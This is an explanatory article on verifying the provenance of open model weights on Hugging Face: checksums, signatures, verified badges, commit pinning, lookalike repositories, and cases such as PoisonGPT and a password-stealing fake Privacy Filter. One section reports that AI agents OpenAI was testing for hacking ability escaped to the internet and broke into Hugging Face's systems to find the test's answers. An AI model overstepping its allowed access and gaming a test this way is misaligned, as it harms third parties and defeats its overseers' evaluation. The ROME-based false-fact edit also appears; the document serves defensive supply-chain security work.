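# Provenance checks for open model weights: what checksums, signatures, verified accounts and safetensors establish

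## How open weights reach a user, and where they can be replaced

Open weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model, published for anyone to download and run. A language model's weights are stored in a set of very large files, and anyone who has the files can run, study, retrain or share the model. Developers usually upload the files to a hub, a website that stores and distributes models, and users download them from there. The largest hub is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. Another is ModelScope, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

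Anyone with an account on a hub can also upload a copy of someone else's model, changed or unchanged, under the same name or a similar one. A downloader who wants the developer's own files can compare a published checksum, look for a verified organization account, verify a cryptographic signature, or choose files in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Each check establishes something different, and a model can pass one and fail another, so they are not interchangeable signs of safety.

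Open weights are largely meant to be copied, so the problem persists. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that open models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. They argue that these long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce a harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off). They also point out that a developer has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies that are already out, which applies to bad copies too.

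Suppose a university research group wants to run Qwen3.8-27B on its own machines. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released this language model of about 27 billion parameters in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, it gained popularity faster than any earlier model on the hub, with more than 13,000 likes in its first month. The group wants to know that what it runs is what Qwen released, though it has no reason to distrust Qwen in particular.

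### What the group downloads

A repository is one model's folder on a hub. In an address such as Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B, "Qwen" is the namespace, or the name of the account that owns the folder, and "Qwen3.8-27B" is the name of the model. Hugging Face's documentation and jifengwu2k's blog post *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) describe much the same set of files in a repository. The right-hand column below shows what someone could achieve by altering each file.

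| File | Contents | Effect of an altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered safetensors files | The weights, split into several parts for large models | Any change in the model's behaviour |
| Index file | A map from each named block of weights to the part that holds it | Software loads a block from the wrong file |
| config.json | The architecture: number of layers, attention heads, vocabulary size | The model fails to load, or computes something else |
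| generation_config.json | Defaults for producing text, such as how randomly to choose words | Different output from identical weights |
| Tokenizer files | The vocabulary, special markers and the formatting of a chat | The model receives different text from what the user typed |
| README.md | The model card: documentation, licence, sample code | The reader follows instructions to another repository |
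| Python files (optional) | Code that some architectures need | Any command runs on the user's machine |

Older repositories may store their weights in pickle, Python's general storage format, which can run code when a program loads the file. The table also shows why "the model" is a less precise term than "the weights". jifengwu2k points out that config.json does not fully define the computation, and that the names of the weight blocks are only conventions until code interprets them. A check that covers only the safetensors files would not detect changes to the tokenizer, the settings or any Python code.

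The files in a repository can change after release. Hugging Face repositories use Git, which records each change as a commit with an identifying hash. The listing for Qwen's repository for an older model, Qwen3-8B, showed 18 commits and a licence file about three months newer than the configuration file. Such edits are usually harmless, but they mean that two people who download "the same model" in different months may get different files. Users can avoid this by pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its commit hash so that the software ignores later changes.

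### From developer to user

On the direct route, someone at Qwen uploads the files to the organization's account, Hugging Face stores them, and the user's software downloads them. Qwen lists the Hugging Face Hub as the home of its official weights, and its release notes also mention ModelScope. It explains that most language-model software will download the files automatically once it has the model's ID. The research group therefore chooses its supplier through that ID, a short string in a script. The software saves the files on a disk, perhaps one that the whole group shares, and later runs load them from there.

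Users can get weights in many ways besides downloading them directly from a hub. Some use a mirror, a server that passes on a hub's files from another address, for speed or because their network blocks the hub. One unofficial proxy relays the pages of Qwen's Qwen3-4B from a web address that belongs to neither Qwen nor Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that it alters the pages, but visitors have to trust the operator not to.

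Other users take a copy from a different account. The account fatymahaly, for example, re-hosts the model the group wants under the same repository name, *Qwen3.8-27B*, and credits the Qwen team as its developer. The sample code on that page loads the re-hosted copy, so a reader who uses it never contacts Qwen's repository. There is no sign of tampering there either. Making such a copy takes almost no effort. Someone duplicated Qwen's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 into a new repository in a single commit, and the commit record lists a Qwen contributor as co-author, so a familiar name in the history is no evidence of who controls the repository.

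The research group cannot refuse all copies, because many useful files exist only as copies. At 16 bits per weight, a model of this size takes about 56 gigabytes, more than most single graphics cards can hold. People with smaller machines use quantized files, whose weights take fewer bits each, often in a format called GGUF. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the hub's own figures, Hugging Face held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models by August 2026, and Qwen itself had published 54 of them, fewer than one in 500. Some re-publishers are well established. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's description of Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models on the hub.

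The hub is too large for anyone to vet by hand. It holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网, and it gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or about 6,500 a day. Software agents created about one in seven of the new repositories in September. The hub has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), up from the 13 million that Hugging Face (2026) reported for 2025. Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face had not closed as of early December 2026, and Nvidia was aiming to close it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

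Qwen is a large target. Alibaba counted over 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, as Rai (2026) reported in August in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models that month, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. By either count, it is common to see a stranger's repository with "Qwen" in its name.

### Six attackers

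Gan and Ghodsi (2025), whose paper *Sentry* presents a system for checking models as they load onto a graphics processor, list three places where an attacker could tamper with a model: in transit between developer, hub and user; in the user's own storage; and on the hub itself. They assume that the developer who signs the model is secure. Dropping that assumption, and adding people who publish their own files without touching the originals, gives six attackers. They are easiest to tell apart by where they act, starting next to the user and moving upstream.

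*The attacker in transit* changes files after they leave the hub. The attacker may operate a mirror, control a network connection, or have write access to the disk where the research group keeps its downloads. Qwen's repository remains intact, so comparing the group's files with the ones on the hub will expose the change.

*The re-uploader* copies the real model, alters it and publishes the result, a tampered re-upload, from another account. This requires no break-in or stolen password, and the altered model may behave like the original on nearly every prompt. The account name is visibly different from the original developer's, so the attack works on people who do not check it or who have good reason to want a converted copy.

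An *impostor* repository or package imitates the developer's identity, and its name might differ from the real one by a single letter. It may contain the real model, a different model, or only a program that steals passwords. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of model repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% have had fewer than 200 in their lifetime. A malicious upload under an unknown name would probably fall in the second group, which suggests why an attacker would borrow a known one.

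*The account hijacker* gets control of the real account, for instance with a stolen password or access token, or takes over a name that the developer has given up. Either way, the namespace is the one the research group expects. Qwen's organization page listed 193 members in early December 2026. According to Hugging Face's documentation, members can contribute to an organization's repositories, though administrators can restrict them by role. The number of Qwen members who can replace a weight file is not public, but an attacker could use the account of any member who can.

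*The hub intruder* breaks into the hub's own systems and may be able to change any repository, along with the checksums and verification badges the hub displays beside it. In 2026, an autonomous AI agent ran a sustained intrusion against Hugging Face, as The AI Wire recounts.

*The developer* trains the unwanted behaviour into the weights and then releases them in the normal way. This could be company policy, but one employee with access to training might also do it. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Because the harmful version is the original, there is no clean version to compare it against, whereas with the other five attackers one exists, at least in principle.

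### Two tools: hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest, from a file of any length. People usually call the hash a checksum when they use it to identify a file. SHA-256, the most common function for this purpose, always produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a 56-gigabyte model. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", with a capital, begins 185f8db3. The function uses no secret, so anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same result.

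SHA-256 pads the file to a whole number of 64-byte blocks and processes them in order. It mixes the first block with a fixed starting value to get a 256-bit result, then mixes each later block with the result of the previous step. The final result is the hash. A 56-gigabyte model needs about 875 million of these steps. Because each step depends on the one before it, changing a single weight near the start changes every later result, including the hash. Gan and Ghodsi also describe an alternative, the Merkle tree, which hashes the blocks separately and then combines the results in pairs until one remains. It suits large files because a computer can process many blocks at once.

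To swap a file without changing its checksum, an attacker needs a different file with the same hash. No practical way to find one is publicly known for SHA-256, and trial and error would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. Finding two files of the attacker's choosing with matching hashes is easier, at about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, but that is still far out of reach and would help only an attacker who had a hand in making both files.

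A hash is a number computed from a file, and to check the file the user still needs the correct number to compare it with. An attacker who can edit the page that shows the checksum can replace both the file and the checksum. The user also needs a new, trustworthy checksum for every release.

Public-key signatures ease that second burden. The signer generates two mathematically related keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature from a file's hash, and anyone can verify it with the public key. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the signer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The user raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which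 matches the file's hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the match fails, and making a new signature that fits 5 requires the secret 7.

With numbers this small, anyone can work out the 7, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use a product of two primes that typically runs to more than 600 digits, and real hashes are much longer than one digit. Other signature schemes use different arithmetic, but signing still requires the private key and verifying requires only the public key.

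A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The research group can conclude that the signer was Qwen only if it got Qwen's public key from a reliable source and Qwen has kept the private key secret.

### Five questions for the research group

The group can compare the hash of its download with a published one. If they match, the download has the same bytes as the file that was originally hashed, provided that the attacker could not have edited the published hash.

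A matching checksum doesn't help if it came from the wrong repository, so the group also needs to know who published the weights. It can rely on the hub to confirm that an account belongs to Qwen, or ask for a signature it can check without trusting the hub. The difference matters most when an attacker has broken into the account or the hub.

Whether loading the weights can run code depends on the file format and on whether the repository includes its own Python code. This question comes before any about the model's answers, because a malicious file can do damage before the model produces any output.

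The original file's checksum can't show whether a quantized copy matches its source. Quantization rewrites the weights, so the comparison fails whether or not someone has tampered with the copy.

Provenance checks don't establish whether a model behaves well. The group could have the right bytes from the right account, with a valid signature and in a format that cannot run code, and still run a model whose developer trained a backdoor into it. The group would have to study the model itself to find that out.

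## Same bytes: what a published checksum proves

A file has integrity when it is identical to some reference file, so you can't call a file intact without specifying the reference.

The research group computes the SHA-256 hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the published checksum. If that checksum is the hash of the file Qwen released, a match means the two files are identical, bit for bit. If an attacker altered the file and published a checksum for the altered version, the group also gets a match and sees the same message. Whether a match shows that the file is Qwen's therefore depends on how the checksum reached the group.

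A checksum is only as trustworthy as the channel that delivered it. One posted next to the download link is enough to detect an interrupted download or a failing disk. To detect an attacker's changes, users need a checksum from a source the attacker could not alter.

### What the hub records

Hugging Face keeps a hash for every file in a repository. Large files, including nearly all weights, get a 64-character SHA-256 hash, which the hub displays on the file's page. Small text files such as config.json get the 40-character SHA-1 hash that Git uses. Git puts a short header in front of the contents before hashing them, so an ordinary SHA-1 tool gives a different hash for the same file.

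Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, a guide to how the client software stores downloads, uses the example of a user who has downloaded two versions of a repository. The repository holds EsperBERTo-small, an Esperanto language model from the account julien-c.

| File | Version 2439f60e… | Version bbc77c81… |
|---|---|---|
| README.md | d7edf6bd… (40 characters) | 7cb18dc9… (40 characters) |
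| pytorch_model.bin (321 MB) | 403450e2… (64 characters) | 403450e2… (64 characters) |

The two versions have different READMEs but the same weights. Anyone can see this by comparing the hashes, without downloading 321 megabytes twice. The client software also uses the hashes to save disk space, by storing the weights once in a file whose name is the hash and pointing both versions to that file.

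The headings of the two right-hand columns are the first characters of commit hashes. Git builds a commit hash in layers. In place of each large file, it keeps a short text called a pointer, which contains the file's SHA-256 hash and size. Git hashes the pointers and the small files, lists these hashes beside the file names, and hashes the list. The commit is another short text that contains the list's hash, the previous commit's hash, the author, the date and a message. The commit hash is the hash of this text.

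Changing one weight changes the file's SHA-256 hash, which changes the pointer, the list of files and finally the commit hash. The 40-character commit hash therefore fixes a whole version of the repository, including the tokenizer, the settings and any Python code, as well as the history before it.

SHA-1 is weaker than SHA-256. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their technique requires the attacker to prepare both files, and Git's developers have since added detection for it. Nobody has publicly shown a way to match the SHA-1 hash of a file that someone else made. Still, a group recording a reference for its weights should use the SHA-256 hash, and keep the commit hash to cover everything else.

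### Pinning a version

Users can choose a version in the client software with the `--revision` option. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the manual for the client's typed commands, the option accepts a branch name, a tag or a commit hash. These differ in how reliably they keep referring to the same version.

The default branch, "main", points to the newest commit. The repository's owner can also move a tag such as "v1.0" by deleting it and recreating it on a different commit. Only a commit hash is a reliable pin, because Git computes it from the contents, so it can't be moved.

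The group also has to be careful where it gets the commit hash. People who lack permission to change a repository can still propose a change, called a pull request, and upload files with it. The hub stores those files in the same repository, under a label such as refs/pr/5, so an address that begins with "Qwen" may return files written by a stranger. Pull requests have commit hashes that look like any others, so a hash copied from a forum post may point to such files. Copying the hash from the history of the main branch avoids this risk.

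Pinning a commit keeps the group on one version but doesn't show that the version is trustworthy. If an attacker takes over Qwen's account a month after the group pins, the group won't receive the attacker's new files, but if it pins after the takeover, it will keep using the attacker's version. Pinning is most useful against repositories whose owners alter them after a harmless first release, and it works best when somebody examined the pinned version before relying on it. It also keeps out the developer's corrections until someone updates the pin.

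### What "hf cache verify" compares

In late 2025, Hugging Face added `hf cache verify`, a command for checking downloads, to version 1.1.0 of its client. A tracking site reposted the release notes as *github huggingface/huggingface_hub v1.1.0*. A member of the research group would type `hf cache verify Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B`.

The command first finds the local files, either in the cache, where the client normally stores downloads, or in a folder the user names with `--local-dir`. It then fetches from the hub the list of files in the chosen version and the hash on record for each. Next it reads the local files and computes their hashes afresh, using SHA-256 for the large ones and Git's method for the small ones. For 56 gigabytes of weights this takes some minutes, depending mostly on disk speed. Finally, it compares the results with the hub's list.

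If every hash agrees, the command prints the number of files and confirms that all checksums match. If any differ, it lists them and exits with an error code, so a script can stop before loading the model. The user should also check the model's name in the output. The sample output in Hugging Face's manual shows a successful check of DeepSeek-OCR in a folder for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. This is presumably a copying error, but in real use such a mismatch would be a reason to stop.

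Suppose the group has version 2439f60e of EsperBERTo-small on a shared disk and someone with access changes a few weights. The file keeps its old name, 403450e2…, because the client assigned that name at download and does not revise it. The change shows up only when the hash is recomputed, which the command does. An edit to the README would also show up, through its 40-character hash. If the group compared its files with version bbc77c81 by mistake, the weights would match and the README would not, although nobody had tampered with either. A mismatch means only that two files differ, so someone still has to work out why.

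By default, the command only warns about missing or extra files and still counts the check as passed. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, looks for weights in a file called model.safetensors before it looks for pytorch_model.bin. An attacker with access to the disk could leave both of EsperBERTo-small's files untouched and add a model.safetensors with altered weights. Every recorded checksum would match, and the library would load the wrong model. The options `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files` turn the warnings into errors, and a group that uses the command for security should set both.

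The command takes the model's ID from the user and the hashes from the hub. If the group had downloaded fatymahaly's copy of Qwen3.8-27B and verified it under that name, the command would have checked the download against that copy's own hashes and passed, whether or not the copy matched the original. An impostor repository passes for the same reason.

The group can also use the command to compare the copy with Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B, by putting the copy in a folder and using `--local-dir`. Weight files that the copyist left unchanged will match Qwen's hashes, but a rewritten model card will not. This works for an exact copy from any source, including a USB stick, but not for quantized files.

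People often use a mirror by changing the address that the client contacts, but the client then fetches the checksums from the mirror as well as the files. A dishonest operator could supply altered files with matching checksums. The command `hf env` prints the address in use under the heading ENDPOINT, and the check is meaningful only if that address is the hub's own.

### Where the reference comes from

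The hub's page is the most convenient source for a reference hash. A small research group could also realistically use hashes from the developer's own website, if the developer publishes them there, or a colleague's copy of the model, if a colleague downloaded it earlier and kept it. The table compares these three references against the six attackers, assuming that the group wants an exact copy of the developer's files.

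| Attacker | Hash on the download page | Hash on the developer's website | Hash of a colleague's earlier download |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | Exposes the change, if the group reads the page directly from the hub | Exposes the change | Exposes the change, if the colleague used another route |
| Re-uploader | Matches the altered file | Exposes the change | Exposes the change, if the colleague has the original |
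| Impostor | Matches the impostor's file | Exposes the impostor | Exposes the impostor, if the colleague has the original |
| Account hijacker | Matches the altered file | Exposes the change, unless the hijacker controls the website too | Exposes the change, if the colleague downloaded before the hijacking |
| Hub intruder | Matches, if the intruder can also change the hub's records | Exposes the change | Exposes the change, if the colleague downloaded before the break-in |
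| Developer | Matches the harmful file | Matches the harmful file | Matches the harmful file |

A checksum on the download page offers little protection because the hub computes it from whatever an account uploads. A re-uploader or someone who hijacks the account therefore gets a correct checksum without forging anything. The checksum reliably detects only tampering in transit, after the hub has computed the hash.

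The developer's website is a better source of hashes because it usually runs on different servers, with different passwords. The group has to find the real site independently, since an impostor's model card can link to an impostor's website. It also needs hashes for the right files. Meta, which develops the Llama models, offers its own downloads alongside the Hugging Face versions. A change note for its llama-stack software, mirrored at git.kvant.cloud, shows that Meta's download of Llama3.2-1B includes a file of checksums, checklist.chk, and that the Hugging Face download does not. Meta's list covers the weights in Meta's format, a single file called consolidated.00.pth, so it can't be used to check a safetensors version of the same model. Because the list comes with the weights, it is hardly a separate reference for someone whose connection to Meta is under attack, though it is one for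 someone who got the model elsewhere.

For Qwen, ModelScope can serve as the developer's website. Alibaba runs it, so a break-in at Hugging Face would not affect it. If Qwen uploaded identical weight files to both hubs, their SHA-256 hashes should match, and the group can compare them without downloading the model twice. But if a Qwen employee used the same password for both accounts, whoever stole it might get into both.

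The colleague's copy is useful because an attacker who takes over an account today cannot alter a file downloaded to a separate machine months ago. The colleague needs no special authority or knowledge of security, and copies from several colleagues who downloaded at different times, over different networks, are better than one. The method does not work on the day of a release, when no earlier download exists. It would also mislead the group if the colleague had downloaded the same bad copy.

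Whichever source the group uses, it should compare all 64 characters. People tend to check only the first few, and an attacker can make those match. Matching the first eight, which hold 32 bits, takes about four billion attempts. SHA-256 processes a file in order, so the attacker can vary some unimportant weights in the last block and repeat only the final step, without rehashing all 56 gigabytes each time. A modern graphics card can make all of these attempts in seconds.

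The bottom row is the same in all three columns, and adding a fourth would not change it, because there is no clean version to hash.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's own systems, where they looked for the test's answers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the agents' entry into the production systems to 11 July and the end of their access to 13 July.

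Hugging Face made the incident public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services use, including those for its cloud accounts and server clusters. The company revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, and advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution. This advice matters for provenance because anyone who holds a developer's token with write permission can act as an account hijacker.

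Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, public datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It also reported that its software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) had passed verification. The company was right to publish these findings so early, but they were provisional, and it was still assessing whether the agents had reached any customer data.

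Hugging Face's longer post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and added that the agents had obtained write access to part of the company's software supply chain. According to a summary by the IT firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the review confirmed the write access but found no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to the company's automated build steps. Published packages and container images matched their expected hashes, and public models were unaffected. The summary adds that the agents reached a small set of source-code repositories and read one stored secret containing 136 keys. It also warns that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that no write access had existed.

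Both summaries link the write access to Hugging Face's own software, not to the repositories where developers keep their models. The agents' goal and actions also make tampering with public weights look unlikely. They wanted test answers, and Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the post-mortem, said every destructive cloud command the agents issued was only a simulated run.

Most of the evidence still comes from the company that suffered the break-in. Outside forensic specialists helped, but noze listed independent confirmation as an open question. Early inventories can also be incomplete, as when a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually found. Comparing packages with their expected hashes, like the research group's own check, depends on Hugging Face having kept those hashes where the agents could not change them.

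A more destructive intruder might have targeted the weights of a model such as Qwen3-8B, which was on the hub well before July. If the intruder could write to the systems that store models and their checksums, the result would depend on how much the intruder changed.

If an intruder replaced only the stored weights, they would no longer match the recorded SHA-256 hash. Anyone who downloaded the model and ran `hf cache verify` would see the mismatch.

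If the intruder added the altered weights as a new commit, the hub would record a new hash for them, and the command would pass. But the commit would be visible in the repository's history, and users who had pinned an earlier commit would still receive the old files.

In the worst case, an intruder replaces the weights under an existing commit and changes the hash the hub reports for them. The hash on the page would then match the file, and `hf cache verify` would pass on a fresh download. Even pinning would fail for most users, because the ordinary client uses the commit hash only to locate files and accepts whatever the hub sends. A user who cloned the repository with Git would be better protected, because Git recomputes each layer of hashes, and an altered SHA-256 value in a pointer would produce a different commit hash from the one the user had recorded.

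Comparing the file with an older download would have exposed even this intruder. A colleague who downloaded Qwen3-8B in June has the original bytes. The colleague also has a record of the hash the hub listed then, because the client names large files in its cache after their hashes. Hugging Face notes that on computers that don't support the file links the cache needs, mainly those running Windows, the client stores files under their ordinary names instead. The record of the hash is then lost.

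The colleague could also use `hf cache verify` to detect the replacement. The command compares the local file with the intruder's hash, so a fresh download of the intruder's file passes, but the original file downloaded in June produces a mismatch. To find out whether the local copy or the hub's version has changed, the colleague computes the SHA-256 hash of the local file and compares it with the file's name. If they match, the local copy is almost certainly as it was in June, and the hub's version has changed since. The contents of a commit should never change, so a mismatch under a pinned commit would be a serious warning for everyone who uses the model.

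Qwen's models have so many users that thousands of earlier copies probably exist outside the hub. One user could warn the rest about a changed file, but only if someone compares it with an earlier copy. A little-used model might have no earlier copy outside the hub, and a model first published during the break-in would have none. For those models, the reference has to come from the developer, either as a hash on a separate website or as a signature. A signature is stronger because an intruder at the hub cannot produce a valid one without the developer's private key.

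## Known publisher: verified accounts, lookalike names and impostor packages

Checksums and signatures help only after someone has decided whose files to look for, and on a hub people mostly decide by name. The research group types Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B into a script because it believes the "Qwen" account belongs to Alibaba's model team. A publisher is "known" when the downloader has good reason to link a hub account to a particular organization outside the hub. Security advice often reduces this to the rule that people should download only from verified accounts. The rule stops most impostors, but it fails when an attacker breaks into the real account, and it excludes some genuine developers.

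### What a name and a badge establish

Only the namespace, the part of a repository's name before the slash, identifies the publisher. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) point out in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, that nobody can create an account under a name that another account currently holds. Account holders can give their own repositories any name, which is how fatymahaly's copy came to have the same model name as Qwen's original.

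The name alone doesn't establish who owns a Hugging Face account, because the site gives an unclaimed name to whoever asks first. According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, users create an organization, an account that several people share, by filling in a short online form. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), a blog post by a security tester who used malicious models in authorized attacks on companies, identifies the way organizations work as the main reason the attacks are feasible. An attacker could register a company's name before the company did, and engineers would join the account believing it was their employer's.

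A badge gives the downloader more evidence of who the publisher is. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, has the word "Verified" on its Hugging Face organization page, next to a link to www.deepseek.com. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* documentation, an organization needs a paid plan (Team or Enterprise) and a verified domain name, such as deepseek.com, to get the badge. The badge appears once the organization's administrators turn on a setting that requires approval for new users with email addresses at that domain.

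Hugging Face does not explain in its documentation how it verifies a domain. GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, displays a similar badge after an organization proves that it owns its domain, according to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*. The organization does this by adding a code to the domain's DNS records, the public settings that direct traffic to a website, which only someone in control of the domain can edit. Hugging Face may well use the same method. It may also vet famous organizations by hand, but its documentation does not mention this.

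The badge ties the account to a web address, but the downloader still has to know whose address it is. That is usually easier than judging an account name, since news reports, research papers and search engines all lead to a company's real website. People should read the address as well as the badge, because an attacker who bought a lookalike domain and a subscription could presumably get a genuine badge for a fake organization.

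A badge doesn't indicate size or reputation either. ThinkDeep AI, with two members and two followers, has one, and so does Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with 340 members and no public models. The badge also doesn't depend on how well an organization's members protect their accounts. Administrators can require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity after the password, but that setting is separate and optional. Free organizations have even less control. According to Hugging Face's guide to its paid plans, people join them with their personal accounts and everyone has access to everything.

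The badge also does not cover the contents of any file. An organization gets it through a domain name and a membership setting, and keeps it regardless of what its members upload afterwards.

Hugging Face also prints "verified" beside individual commits, where it means only that the commit has a valid cryptographic signature. In ApiCheck's *QwenAPI*, a small application from an ordinary account, the label appears beside a commit that created a 31-byte file. It doesn't connect ApiCheck with Qwen or any other organization.

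### PoisonGPT and the fake Privacy Filter

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French startup, altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights, to spread one false fact. When asked who first landed on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin. The original model came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Mithril published its version, which it called PoisonGPT, under the namespace "EleuterAI", without the "h".

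Mithril made the change with ROME, a published technique for editing single facts. ROME treats one matrix in the middle of the network as a lookup table that takes in a vector representing a subject and returns a vector carrying facts about it. ROME replaces this matrix, *W*, with *W* + *uv*<sup>T</sup>, where *u* and *v* are vectors. For an input *x*, this adds *u* multiplied by the number *v*·*x* to the output. ROME calculates *v* so that this number is close to zero for ordinary inputs and large for the chosen subject, and *u* so that the new output leads to the false answer.

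The edited matrix holds about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model, and the edit barely affects the model's other behavior. Mithril found that the original and edited versions differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model can recognize toxic text. A user who tried a few dozen questions would have had little chance of noticing the edit. Comparing the weights' SHA-256 hash with the one in EleutherAI's repository would have exposed it, but people who have misread the name have no reason to check.

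Unlike PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration, Open-OSS/privacy-filter was meant to steal passwords. OpenAI had released the real Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal information in text, in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company HiddenLayer found the imitation on 7 May. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

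The repository had the same model name as OpenAI's and a namespace that sounded plausible for an open-source release. Its model card copied the original almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF, but added an instruction to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows or the Python script loader.py on other systems.

The script began with a fake training run to look like ordinary AI software. It then called a misleadingly named function, `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which turned off the check that confirms a website's identity, fetched a short text from a public note-sharing site and ran the command it found there in a hidden window. On Windows, this command led to a program that asked for administrator rights, exempted itself from Microsoft's antivirus software and stole saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux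 and macOS, the command failed without an error message. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it.

The attackers kept the command on another site, so they could change the attack without touching the repository. Pinning a commit would not have protected users, because the same loader.py would still have fetched whatever command the attackers had most recently posted.

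HiddenLayer judged the repository's popularity figures almost certainly false. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Nobody knows how many of the 244,000 downloads came from real people. Download counts are a poor guide to trust even when nobody has inflated them. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that they measure activity on the hub, and a script can produce that activity as easily as a person can.

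A user who looked for OpenAI's badge and web address would have ended up at openai/privacy-filter instead. The same check would have protected users from PoisonGPT, because "EleuterAI" had no claim to EleutherAI's domain. It would also have protected them from anthfu, another user to whom HiddenLayer traced some of the suspicious accounts. On 24 April, anthfu uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader. Five had "GGUF" in their names, including a supposed quantized version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But Qwen itself publishes so few quantized files that people are used to getting them from strangers, and the check would also have ruled out most of the honest conversions.

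### How common lookalike names are

In June 2025, researchers from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large count of lookalike names on Hugging Face. They compared the names of about a million models with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and the names of about 220,000 datasets with those of the top 100 trending datasets. They also searched the names of organizations.

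| Type | Number examined | Lookalikes found | Share with signs of bad intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious or harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% appeared to be deliberate impersonation, judging from a sample |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The researchers called the 1,574 models, about one in 650 of those examined, "potentially malicious". All had names close enough to famous ones to attract suspicion, but only about 164, or one in 6,200 of all the models examined, had anything else wrong with them.

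The true number of harmful lookalikes could be higher or lower than the count. A comparison with the top 100 models misses imitations of less popular ones, and a count at one moment misses repositories that Hugging Face has already removed. Inspection also has trouble detecting a model like PoisonGPT, which contained no malicious program and worked normally on almost every question. The count could also be too high, because some of the suspicious repositories may be clumsy experiments by students. The hub has roughly tripled in size since the count.

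Similar names are weak evidence of impersonation. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, found that small changes to a name are part of the normal convention. For software packages, by contrast, a one-letter change is a warning sign. Edit distance, a standard measure of similarity, is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into another. "EleutherAI" and "EleuterAI" are one edit apart, but so are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which are both genuine. Ignoring capitals, "openai" and "Open-OSS" are four edits apart, so a filter loose enough to catch the fake Privacy Filter would also flag many harmless repositories.

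| Genuine name | Similar name | Who or what was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B | EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B | A security company's demonstration |
| openai/privacy-filter | Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Password thieves |
| deepseek-ai | deepseek-community | Volunteers |
| Qwen | qwen-llm | Unknown |
| Qwen/Qwen3-8B | Qwen/Qwen3-4B | Qwen, with a smaller model |

DeepSeek Community, a volunteer account, describes itself as unofficial and points to deepseek-ai as the company's own account. The account qwen-llm, by contrast, has 18 followers, no models and no stated owner. It could belong to an admirer, to someone at Alibaba who reserved the name, or to someone who plans to misuse it. The owner of an empty account can also upload a harmful model later, so a clean record today doesn't show that the account is safe.

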